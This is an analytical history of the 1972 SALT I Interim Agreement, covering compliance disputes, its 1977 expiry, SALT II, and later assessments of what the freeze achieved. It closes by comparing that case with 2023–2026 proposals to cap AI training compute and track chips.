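The Carter administration sent the Senate a report on compliance in February 1978 and published an updated account in July 1979, while seeking approval for SALT II. Buchheim gave the official view in a written answer to Senator Charles Percy: in every case, either the Soviet Union had stopped the practice or further information had removed the concern, and none of the practices had affected the strategic balance. Graybeal, who had left the government and said he spoke only for himself, knew of no Soviet violation of either the ABM Treaty or the Interim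 Agreement.

Melvin Laird, a former secretary of defense, had argued the opposite in a December 1977 *Reader's Digest* article, accusing the Soviet Union of repeated and flagrant violations. Graybeal thought the article stretched the facts considerably. The Heritage Foundation made a more careful case. It accepted that the SS-19 violated only an American statement, but argued that the pattern of Soviet behaviour mattered more than the legality of each act. The SS-19 fits well with the foundation's claim that Soviet negotiators had kept terms vague wherever clear ones would have restricted a forthcoming weapon.

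The administration and its critics disagreed about the facts on only a few points. In 1975 American satellites detected intense infrared radiation from the Soviet Union, which raised the possibility that lasers were blinding them. Blinding the satellites would have broken the ban on interfering with verification. The administration attributed the radiation to large fires at breaks in natural gas pipelines. The Heritage study, drawing on the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, disputed this on the grounds that the radiation was 10 to 1,000 times as intense as a missile launch or a natural fire, and that other satellite images showed no natural source. The administration also said that Soviet encoding of missile test data had not impeded verification, and that it did not believe Moscow had deployed mobile ICBMs. Critics doubted both claims. Deploying mobile ICBMs would have contradicted another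 unilateral American statement, but not the text of the agreement.

Some Soviet practices stopped only after they could have served their purpose. The Heritage study reported that the Soviets conducted more than a dozen SA-5 radar tests before the United States complained, and argued that these were enough to collect the data Soviet engineers wanted. The official findings do not settle this, because evidence that an activity ended does not show what it had already achieved. But the critics' broader suspicion was hard to disprove, since they could treat even a Soviet concession as a sign that the work was complete.

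Much like the critics, Graybeal told the senators that "the spirit of the agreement" was an American invention with little meaning for the Soviets, who went by its letter. But he did not conclude that every term had to be exact. A precise limit can invite the other side to design around it, and he thought the broad wording of the concealment rule gave the United States more freedom to challenge suspicious activity. The Heritage study argued that the exemption for current practices made the rule almost worthless. There was evidence for both views. The Soviet yards kept their covers, but the broad rule also gave Moscow grounds to challenge the Minuteman shelters, which the United States eventually gave up. On heavy missiles, the United States had only its own statement to cite, and its complaints in the Commission did not lead to the removal of any SS-19s.

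## The missed deadline and the expiry of the agreement, 1974–1977

The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, but SALT II, the treaty meant to replace it, was not ready to sign until June 1979. The two governments had agreed on its main numerical limits by November 1974. Negotiators then spent years on cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber, neither of which the 1972 freeze covered, and in March 1977 a new American president asked for much deeper cuts.

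### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

Gerald Ford became president in August 1974, after Nixon resigned. In September he and Kissinger agreed with Gromyko to push the talks forward in Moscow the following month, according to a study held by the Reagan Library. They planned for Ford and Brezhnev to then announce an agreement in principle at Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast, and conclude the treaty when Brezhnev visited the United States. The two leaders made the announcement as planned, but Brezhnev never made that visit.

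At Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November, the two leaders agreed to limit each country to 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, counting ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers together. No more than 1,320 of the missile launchers could hold missiles with MIRVs. The ceilings covered bombers and MIRVs, which the freeze had left out, and were equal for both countries, in line with the Jackson amendment.

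The Soviet Union dropped its demand to count American aircraft in Europe, and Ford stopped asking for cuts in Soviet heavy missiles. Gromyko later described these concessions to Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, as a direct exchange. In the published translation he refers to American "mobile ground-based systems", but he probably meant the forward-based aircraft, since the United States had no mobile ICBMs.

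The ceilings were also high enough that neither country had to give up much immediately. At the end of 1972 each had about 2,200 launchers and bombers, 200 below the new limit. The United States planned to have 1,046 launchers with MIRVs under its existing programmes, and the ceiling on such launchers allowed another 274.

The negotiators later found a way to count MIRVed missiles without inspectors. If a country had tested a type of missile even once with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them. Radars and listening posts could detect the tests. The rule overstated the number of MIRVed missiles if some carried single warheads, and it still did not count individual warheads.

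Under the *Vladivostok Agreement*, a joint statement by Ford and Brezhnev, the Interim Agreement would stay in force until October 1977, and a new agreement would run from then until the end of 1985. The two leaders saw "favourable prospects" for completing the new agreement in 1975, almost two years before the Interim Agreement was due to expire.

### Cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies low to its target. It is much slower than a ballistic missile, but a bomber can carry many cruise missiles and launch them from outside the enemy's air defences. By the mid-1970s the United States was well ahead in this technology.

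The two governments disagreed about whether the Vladivostok terms limited cruise missiles on bombers. The Soviets held that the leaders had made no exception for any type of missile, while the Americans held that the leaders had discussed only ballistic missiles. Carter told Gromyko in September 1977 that he had questioned Ford and Kissinger and studied the reports of the meeting, and that nobody there had mentioned cruise missiles. If he was right, the leaders had agreed on nothing about cruise missiles, so neither government could rely on Vladivostok to settle the question.

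Cruise missiles were also difficult to count because, unlike silos, they were small and had no single obvious purpose. Carter acknowledged that the United States had launched the same missile from the air, the ground and the sea. Gromyko argued that a country could test a cruise missile from an aircraft and then produce ground- and sea-launched versions by the thousand, "like pancakes".

American officials thought the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, might be able to reach the United States, which would put it under the ceiling of 2,400. The Soviet side regarded it as a medium-range aircraft. The question was still unsettled when Carter met Gromyko on 23 September 1977. According to the Soviet account, *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1977), Carter believed Moscow was offering to keep the bomber's range to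 2,200 kilometres. Gromyko replied that this was its present range, and that Moscow promised only not to increase it enough to hit American territory.

Gromyko pointed out that the two countries were at least 5,500 kilometres apart. Carter replied that an aircraft could fly its maximum distance one way, and asked for an exact limit. He thought the Soviet Union was building 30 Backfires a year. Gromyko refused to give a number, saying the Americans already had the facts.

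Ford's officials had tried to postpone both disputes. In the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, they proposed leaving the Backfire and cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range unlimited for now. A protocol would commit both governments to negotiate on them, aiming to agree before 3 October 1977. Moscow did not accept this. Postponement had worked in 1972, but leaving out MIRVs then had favoured the United States, and postponing limits on cruise missiles would have favoured it again. When Ford left office in January 1977, more than two years after Vladivostok, there was still no treaty.

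### The March 1977 proposal and the May plan

When Carter took office, the agreement had a little over eight months left. At the end of March his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took a much more ambitious proposal to Moscow. It would have cut each side to between 1,800 and 2,000 delivery vehicles and halved Soviet heavy missiles to 150. Vance also had a fallback that kept the Vladivostok ceilings and postponed the questions of cruise missiles and the Backfire.

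The Soviet leaders rejected both. According to the summary of the meetings in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), they thought the main proposal went against their agreement with Ford. Their complaint that it was unbalanced was also reasonable, since only the Soviet Union had modern heavy missiles to give up. Gromyko later told Vance that the plan would have benefited only the United States, and objected that officials in Washington had commented on the talks with "lightning speed".

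Vance defended the proposal to senators at a closed hearing that November, later published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). He described it as the core of what the United States wanted and claimed that Moscow had since moved considerably towards ideas it had flatly rejected in March. His claim has some support. By September the Soviet Union had accepted a lower overall ceiling and a separate limit on ICBMs with MIRVs, though it had not agreed to cut its heavy missiles.

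The proposal's failure in March used up time that Carter could not spare, but it was not the only cause of the missed deadline. Vance and Gromyko had a new framework within about seven weeks, whereas the earlier dispute over cruise missiles and the Backfire had lasted more than two years.

Vance and Gromyko worked out the framework in Geneva from 18 to 20 May. According to the State Department's account, Vance first suggested three documents: a new two-year interim agreement, a treaty lasting until 1985, and a statement of principles for a third round of talks, SALT III. Gromyko complained that one document had suddenly become three, and said he wanted everything in a single treaty. On the last day Vance accepted a Soviet protocol in place of the new interim agreement. Gromyko agreed to a treaty and a protocol but not yet to the statement of principles, which Moscow accepted later.

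Under the resulting plan, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty would build on the Vladivostok accord. The protocol would last about three years and cover disputed subjects such as cruise missiles and mobile ICBMs, leaving longer-term limits on them to SALT III. The protocol was another temporary measure, but because it was attached to the treaty, it could not replace the Interim Agreement if the treaty was late.

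The New Zealand Press Association reported from Washington, in *International S.A.L.T. deadlock broken*, that American officials already doubted the work would be finished by October, and that the two countries might extend the deadline.

### How close they came in September

Gromyko met Carter in Washington on 23 September and again on 27 September, six days before the agreement expired. The table compares the positions they had reached with the Vladivostok terms and the final treaty.

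| | Vladivostok, 1974 | US, September 1977 | USSR, September 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,400 | 2,160 | 2,400, later 2,250 | 2,400, later 2,250 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,200 |
| Missiles with MIRVs plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | no limit | 1,320 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| ICBMs with MIRVs | no limit | 820 | 820 | 820 |

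They had also agreed to keep the Soviet Union's limit of 308 heavy missiles. The remaining numerical differences were 90 delivery vehicles and 50 missiles with MIRVs. According to the State Department's record of the second meeting, Carter wanted the lower limit on missiles with MIRVs because it left room for 120 American bombers with cruise missiles, which he could present to Congress as balancing the Soviet heavy missiles.

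The Americans said they could not be sure which launchers at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, held missiles with MIRVs, and they wanted to count all of them. Gromyko called this problem "artificially contrived" and insisted that American satellites could tell the launchers apart. He still agreed to count every launcher at both fields toward the limit of 820, a concession he called painful.

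The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about missile testing. Carter wanted to stop tests of all new ICBMs, while Moscow would stop only tests of new ICBMs with MIRVs. Carter argued that a country could test a new missile without MIRVs and later fit it with warheads it had already tested. Gromyko asked since when the United States had been technically underdeveloped. The two countries also disagreed about testing cruise missiles from aircraft, and had not yet settled how to prevent either of them from evading the treaty by transferring weapons to allies.

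Gromyko thought the talks were on the "home stretch". He and Carter sent the remaining questions to their delegations in Geneva, and the delegations took almost 21 months to resolve them. So an extension of a few months would not have been enough, even though the main numbers were nearly settled.

### Two statements in place of an extension

The two governments dealt with the deadline by issuing separate statements. Vance released the American one on 23 September, stating that the United States intended to take no action inconsistent with the Interim Agreement or the goals of the negotiations, provided that the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet government stated the same intention within days, on condition that the United States did likewise. Both governments limited their restraint to the period in which they were completing the talks, and neither gave an end date.

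A formal extension was legally possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study for the Senate, cites an American treaty with Spain. In 1981 the Senate consented to extend it by eight months while the two countries negotiated a successor. But according to the study, extending an agreement is in practice much like making a new one. In 1972 Congress had approved a five-year agreement, so Carter would probably have needed another vote to extend it.

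That vote would have been awkward because the 1972 ceilings were unequal and Congress had asked for a successor with equal limits. Opponents could have used a debate on a short extension to attack SALT II before it was finished. Carter may also have worried that an extension would remove the pressure to finish, although open-ended statements did little to preserve that pressure.

Moscow's reasons are harder to establish. Gromyko had resisted a separate interim agreement in May and wanted a single treaty covering everything, so he had little reason to welcome another vote in Congress on a temporary measure. Parallel statements kept the 1972 ceilings in place without renegotiation.

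The United States had to do little under the arrangement, since it had no additional missile launchers to deploy and did not expect its first Trident submarine until 1979 at the earliest. The Soviet Union was still adding submarines, so it had to keep retiring old launchers to stay within the terms.

### Section 33 and the force of the statements

Like the standstill in 1972, the statements raised the question under section 33 of whether a president could limit American forces without a treaty or legislation. This time the administration answered that the statements created no obligation.

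The State Department and Michael Glennon, counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, concluded that the statements were not an international agreement. Glennon, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argued that international law did not govern them, that no one had bargained for an exchange of promises, and that the two governments did not intend to make an agreement. He also held that there were no "parties".

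The argument about intention is persuasive, because both governments announced what they intended to do and avoided promising to do it. The claim that there was no exchange is weaker, because the statements had matching terms and each depended on the other side's restraint. The Congressional Research Service notes that parallel declarations can amount to a binding agreement if their content shows one, whatever their form. In 1974 the International Court of Justice had gone further and held France to its public declarations that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. But the court relied on France's intention to be bound, and the American and Soviet governments had taken care not to express such an intention.

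The Justice Department's best defence of the 1972 standstill had been that Nixon was about to ask Congress to approve it. Carter had no finished treaty to submit, so he relied much more on the claim that his statement was not binding. Congress passed no law extending the freeze or authorising the statements. Its inaction left the administration's reading of section 33 in place but did not settle whether a president could use the same method to limit American forces indefinitely.

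After 3 October 1977, therefore, international law no longer required either country to keep to the launcher ceilings. Either could stop without giving six months' notice or naming extraordinary events. The State Department later explained this kind of political commitment in connection with a 1991 nuclear arms treaty. It said a government can withdraw without legal penalty, but until it does, the other side has every reason to expect it to keep its word and may respond politically if it does not.

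Some legal obligations survived the Interim Agreement's expiry because they were part of the ABM Treaty. That treaty had its own ban on interfering with the satellites each country used to check compliance with it. It also kept the Standing Consultative Commission in place, where the two governments could still discuss the launcher limits. But when critics accused the Soviet Union in 1978 of having two submarines too many, the limit they cited was no longer legally binding.

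### The unused threat to leave the ABM Treaty

The five years also passed without the fuller agreement that the United States had demanded on 9 May 1972, in what NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* lists as Unilateral Statement A. The United States had threatened in that statement to leave the ABM Treaty if no such agreement was reached, but Carter did not withdraw.

Under the statement, failure of the talks could justify withdrawal but did not require it. Congress had endorsed withdrawal only if the failure also threatened the survival of American deterrent forces. With a treaty apparently close, Carter could hardly argue that the talks had failed.

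Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would also have gained the United States little. It had closed its only missile-defence site, in North Dakota, in 1976, while the Soviet Union still had interceptors around Moscow. Ending the treaty would have let the Soviet Union expand a working system and might have wrecked the talks on offensive weapons. At the treaty's first five-year review, in November 1977, the two governments agreed that it was working well and needed no amendment. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because of the threat of missiles from countries other than Russia.

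The threat may have encouraged Moscow to keep negotiating, but it lost its force once the United States valued the ABM Treaty more than meeting the deadline.

### SALT II

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, more than seven years after the Interim Agreement was signed. The final ceilings were much closer to those agreed at Vladivostok than to those Carter proposed in March 1977. According to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*, the United States had about 2,150 strategic systems and could add more under the limit of 2,250, while the Soviet Union would have to remove about 300. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States never ratified the treaty, but Carter and then Ronald Reagan promised to observe its terms as long as Moscow did, as the *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* page records.

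## What analysts later concluded the freeze had achieved

The case for the Interim Agreement depended on a forecast of what the Soviet Union would have built by 1977 without it. Critics at the time thought the forecast was inflated, and later historians have asked whether American leaders wanted the freeze for the reasons they gave.

### The forecast behind the freeze

The United States had no plan to add missile launchers and, in the view of Kissinger's office, could not have competed with the Soviet Union in numbers before 1978. Soviet shipyards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern boats within five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. Supporters of the agreement also cited a projection of 1,000 more Soviet ICBMs and over 90 submarines. On these figures, the freeze stopped a good deal of Soviet construction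 but no American construction.

Van Cleave (1972), a political scientist who had advised the American delegation, told the Senate that he did not believe the projections. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, he compared them with the Defense Department's forecasts from before the signing. In its latest annual report, the department had said that the Soviet Union might have finished building silos for its existing types of ICBM. The department's submarine forecasts, extended at eight boats a year, came to between 66 and 69 boats by mid-1977.

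| Soviet forces in 1977 | ICBM launchers | Modern missile submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Projection used to defend the freeze | about 2,600 | over 90 |
| Kissinger's office | no figure | 80–85 |
| Earlier Defense Department reports, extended by Van Cleave | little further growth | 66–69 |
| Limit under the freeze | about 1,618 | 62 |

Part of the disagreement over submarines probably came from different ways of counting them. Kissinger's office started from about 41 boats in service or under construction in 1972. The Defense Department, apparently counting only finished boats, did not expect 41 or 42 until the end of 1973.

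Van Cleave also objected that the comparison assumed the United States would do nothing while the Soviet Union kept building. Nixon had suggested that he would spend an extra $15 billion a year without an agreement, so the objection is fair. But even with that money, the United States could not have built many new launchers before 1978.

### What the Soviet Union went on to build

Testing these forecasts properly would require the Soviet construction plans for 1972 to 1977. Soviet construction in those years is only indirect evidence, and it supports different conclusions for silos and submarines.

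The 1972 projection for ICBMs looks much too high. It implied 200 new launchers a year, but the yearly increase had already dropped to 36 in 1972. Silos take time to build, so Soviet planners had probably cut back on new ones well before Nixon went to Moscow. Kissinger's office partly conceded this, noting that perhaps the Soviets "did not intend to go above present numbers". Van Cleave expected the Soviets to focus on replacing missiles in existing silos, as they largely did, and thought this could absorb almost all of their ICBM production.

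He also gave a reason to be cautious about his own argument. American forecasters had repeatedly predicted that the Soviet buildup would level off, only for it to exceed the level they predicted. A ban on new silos therefore had some value as insurance, even if Moscow had no immediate plans to build more.

The case for the freeze is stronger on submarines. The Soviet Union built up to the limit of 62 boats, and in 1978 the dispute was over whether it had 62 or 64. It would probably have built more without the limit. The freeze prevented only a few boats if the older Defense Department figures were right, or around twenty if Kissinger's office was right.

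The freeze also required Moscow to retire old launchers to make room for new ones. Kissinger's office considered the old land-based missiles most useful for a first strike, because their launchers were too weakly protected to survive an attack. The Soviet Union might have scrapped them anyway, as the United States had scrapped its Atlas and Titan I missiles. But it fell behind on the required dismantling in 1976, which suggests that the agreement was making it retire launchers faster than it otherwise would have.

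### The critics' case

Critics mainly charged that the freeze accepted Soviet gains in numbers, shifted the competition to the quality of weapons, and gave both governments new reasons to spend.

The record supports the charge about numbers. By Van Cleave's account, the Soviet Union had about 1,040 ICBMs when the talks opened and had just begun to deploy modern missile submarines. By May 1971 it had about 1,450 ICBMs and 400 SLBMs in service or under construction, and the freeze allowed more than 1,600 ICBMs and at least 740 SLBMs. A freeze in 1969 would have preserved an American lead, but Moscow had no interest in one then, and Van Cleave acknowledged that it had rejected American proposals he would have preferred. The Soviet Union made most of these gains during the talks, and the agreement let it keep them and add more submarines.

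The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) compared official predictions from 1972 about the quality of Soviet missiles with what happened later. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, had expected the limit on launchers to slow Soviet progress, because further gains would have to wait for better technology. General Allison had thought the Soviets would not put MIRVs on all their SS-9s. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new ICBMs, three of them with MIRVs. The study concluded that SALT I had not slowed Soviet momentum at all.

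That conclusion is about right for missile technology, but it does not show that the freeze caused the new competition. The first SS-19 test came only six months after the agreement took effect, so Soviet engineers must have started work on the missile earlier. The American MIRV programmes were older still. The freeze did not restrict this competition, and by banning new silos it may have encouraged both countries to put more effort into it. Even Van Cleave, a critic of the agreement, expected the same Soviet modernisation with or without it.

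The evidence on spending is mixed. The agreement gave politicians an argument for new weapons, but that argument often failed. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Overselling and Underperforming* argues that the Nixon administration presented SALT I as good for American security only if key modernisation programmes went ahead. Time's *The Detente Dilemma* reports that the administration raised the defence budget by some 5 per cent after the first SALT agreement and the Vietnam ceasefire, but complains that opponents of new weapons could now say these would jeopardise the talks. Laird had named Trident, the B-1 and a new defence for missile silos as necessary alongside the freeze. As the Heritage Foundation pointed out, only Trident was still viable when the freeze ended.

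### What opened archives show about American motives

Scholars long explained superpower arms control mainly as a search for strategic stability, a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) traces this view to theorists such as Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, and questions whether it guided the agreements. Schelling thought the 1972 accords had fitted his ideas well. But by 1985, according to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), he was complaining that negotiators had been counting weapons while ignoring accuracy, speed and the number of warheads per target.

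Leaving out MIRVs was a strange mistake if the aim was stability. Historians working from declassified records have explained it by re-examining what Nixon and his advisers wanted. Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* that one of American leaders' central purposes in the talks was to steer nuclear competition towards areas where the United States had an advantage. Nixon, Kissinger and Laird balanced this purpose against the views of officials who wanted cooperation, and still had to give Congress a coherent rationale.

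John Maurer's earlier article, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), quotes a May 1969 memorandum in which Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could freeze the strategic relationship in a way that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The article's main case is the ABM Treaty. Smith and Rogers wanted to restrict missile defences because they thought them destabilising. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, saw them as an American strength but doubted that Congress would pay for a large system, and wanted to hold the Soviets back until it would. Both groups could support the same treaty because they were thinking about different time spans.

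The Interim Agreement suited that kind of coalition even better because it had an end date. It gave officials who wanted restraint an immediate ceiling and left those who wanted an advantage five years to prepare for the next round. Kissinger's office noted with approval that new American submarines, missiles and bombers would be nearly ready just as the freeze came up for review.

James Cameron's book *The Double Game* puts more weight on domestic politics. It uses declassified records of conversations that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon had with their closest advisers. According to the Wilson Center's *The Demise of America's First Missile Defense System*, the book finds that all three presidents struggled to reconcile their convictions about the arms race with public demands, and hid what they believed. Nixon had little political freedom. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first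 phase of his ABM system, and his vice president had to break the tie.

In his 2020 essay, Cameron also describes a motive that Washington and Moscow shared. Both worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, restless allies and the future of Germany, and both used arms control to protect a world order they dominated. Washington also had to convince its allies that it could still defend them, which meant continuing to improve its weapons. On this reading, the political settlement depended in part on continuing the race in technology.

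These accounts undercut a complaint that critics made while Nixon was in office, including in a U.S. Senate hearing, that the United States had approached SALT as a cooperative process rather than a competitive one. The archives show that officials were weighing competitive advantage from the first months of the administration. It is less clear that they had a consistent plan. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of a biography of Paul Nitze, stresses that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal as part of their wider policy of détente. The confusion over submarines in the spring of 1972 also looks more like a result of haste than of strategy.

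### Inspection and the limits of agreement

Governments seldom agree to limit arms, even though an agreed balance would be cheaper than an arms race, and their motives do not explain why. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) propose that checking compliance can itself be dangerous, because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

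Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period the secret effort costs k and has a probability λ of succeeding. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ, using only its own intelligence. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race, G is what the cheater gains by succeeding compared with getting caught, and δ is the weight that states give to the next period. An agreement without inspectors is possible only if

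δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The left side is the most the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, and with δ close to 1, cheating has an expected profit of 3, and the agreement can hold if τ is at least about 0.22.

If a state's own intelligence is not enough to verify compliance, inspectors can make up the difference. But what they learn may also give the inspecting state a military advantage. Where that advantage is large, no amount of access satisfies both governments, and they reach no agreement.

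The 1972 freeze fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well because it limited launchers. In their online appendix, they compare it with the American freeze proposal of 1964, which called for extensive inspections. Moscow refused them, and American officials privately feared that inspectors would learn about American warheads. By the time of SALT I, both sides could count launchers by satellite, so the negotiators dropped the inspections.

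But the comparison does not isolate the effect of satellites, because by 1972 the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up, which gave it another reason to accept a freeze. Coe and Vaynman mention this only in a footnote. They also misdate SALT I to 1979, which makes the interval between the two cases fifteen years instead of eight.

The theory is less able to explain what the freeze left out. Each side could track the other's missile tests from outside its territory, yet they did not ban MIRV tests. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement. But in 1970 the White House wanted the MIRVs themselves more than a test ban that would have preserved the American lead. Their appendix also reports that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviets would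 refuse. Smith suspected something similar about the MIRV offer. The freeze was possible because each side could check the other's compliance, but both governments also had to want the limit.

### Whether being interim helped the next treaty

The temporary form made the freeze possible. Nixon accepted lower numbers for five years but would not make the submarine limits permanent. Even Van Cleave said the agreement was tolerable only if it really was interim and led directly to a better one.

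The freeze's effect on SALT II is harder to establish. In 1972, Kissinger's office expected the new American weapons to strengthen the American position in the next talks. Van Cleave thought the United States would enter those talks weaker, and asked why the Soviets should give up later what they had just gained.

The temporary freeze did not lock in the Soviet lead in numbers. At Vladivostok, only two years after the freeze took effect, Moscow accepted equal ceilings, and SALT II would eventually have required it to remove about 250 launchers and bombers. But the Soviet Union kept all its heavy missiles. Nitze had told the Senate in 1972 that the next negotiation should offer a chance to reduce them and so ease the threat to Minuteman. American negotiators tried to get them reduced but eventually gave up.

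Postponing the hardest subjects also made some of them harder to settle. A MIRV ban in 1970 would have come before either country had a large MIRV force. By the time of SALT II, both had built one, and the treaty could only cap them. The promise of a later agreement also gave both governments a reason to protect programmes they might trade or need. US cruise missiles, for example, became a bargaining counter but also an obstacle to SALT II.

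A permanent treaty limited to launchers would have left out the same weapons, so the five-year term can't be blamed for all of this. Cameron (2022), in *Soviet-American Strategic Arms Limitation and the Limits of Co-operative Competition*, finds that SALT I struck a temporary balance between cooperation and competition. He attributes the failure of SALT II largely to both governments' contradictory use of the talks to pursue an advantage over each other. American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) instead emphasises Carter's naive expectations and a system of deterrence that was hard to change. Neither explanation depends on the Interim Agreement having been temporary, though its end date gave each government a point at which to hope for better terms.

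## Proposals to cap AI training and what a cap would count, 2023–2026

Anyone drafting a cap on AI training has to decide what to count, as the SALT negotiators did when they settled on launchers. A 2023 treaty draft counted the computation used to develop a model, and a 2025 draft counts both that computation and the chips that perform it. A plan published in 2026 would track chips but limit what finished models can do. All three proposals respond to the fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it.

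### Three proposals

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. States would ban developing AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes, and would regulate those above 10²¹. They would report the locations of their large concentrations of chips and negotiate inspections later. The ban would have no end date. The parties would review the upper limit at least once a year, and a new international agency could lift it given compelling evidence that developers could build human-level AI safely.

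*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed draft, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Like the 2023 treaty, it bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the developers are using only approved methods. Smaller runs need no permission. People can keep using models trained before the agreement, but a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to any further training run on them.

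This cap is below the level developers had already reached. The MIRI draft estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The launcher freeze started from existing levels, whereas the MIRI draft would limit new training to below the frontier, partly to leave a margin for better methods.

The draft also limits chips, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip. Any group of chips faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. The two limits support each other, because 16 H100s running efficiently take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The agreement would last indefinitely, and according to the proposal, the halt might have to continue for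 decades.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its "Plan A" in July 2026. The announcement, *AI 2040*, recommends the plan through a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, summarised the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could audit. Companies would keep training better models under a capability ceiling that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

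Semafor described Plan A as a temporary pause in frontier research, but Alexander describes much of it as a controlled advance. A controlled advance depends on repeated decisions about how high to set the ceiling. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how governments would see all large-scale computing but gives no procedure for making those decisions.

| | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | MIRI, 2025 | Plan A, 2026 |
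|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | compute used to develop a model | compute per training run, unmonitored chips, research | capability of models, location of chips |
| Main limit | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, 16 H100-equivalents | a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| Duration | no end date, yearly review | unlimited | until about 2040 |
| Arms-control precedents | none in the treaty text | many, including SALT I | START, New START and the Iran nuclear deal, in Alexander's summary |

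The MIRI paper cites SALT I only as one of the agreements that forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means. The citation appears in its notes on declaring chips. The paper's own text repeats the 1972 ban on "deliberate concealment measures" but omits the exception for existing construction practices. The paper does not discuss the freeze's five-year term or the growth in warheads that the freeze allowed.

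### What to count

Ideally, a cap would limit danger directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers requiring developers to get international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It falls back on compute thresholds because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to support such a rule. Scher and his co-authors would also have preferred to limit capability, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas a developer can estimate FLOP in advance.

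The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its Scientific Advisory Board, gives two reasons for regulating compute. The first is that frontier developers cannot do without it, and the amount they use for training has doubled about every six months for a decade. The second is that large-scale development is detectable. However, the hardware is much easier to detect than the number of operations it performs. Satellites cannot measure how many operations a chip has performed, just as they could not count warheads.

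Chips are easier to count. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Sales records can show where many of the chips went. Satellites can also detect the substations and heavy power lines that large data centres need, and the heat they give off.

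The next table combines estimates from the MIRI paper of how fast different clusters could reach the cap with its assessments of how easily governments could find them. The power figures assume 700 watts per H100 and leave out cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | easy |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | probably feasible for intelligence services |
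| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | increasingly difficult |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | challenging |

The clusters that could break the cap fastest are also the hardest to hide, but finding them is not enough to verify compliance, because they also have lawful uses. An extra silo violated the 1972 freeze by existing, whereas a declared cluster of 10,000 chips could serve customers one week and exceed the cap in little more than a day the next, without the building looking any different from above.

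Data-centre capacity, measured in megawatts, is probably the easiest unit to check from outside, but it has the loosest connection to danger. The same electricity can run an old model for customers or train a new one, and newer chips do more work per watt. Plan A's capability ceiling is closest to what people fear, but inspectors can check compliance only by testing a model that has already been trained.

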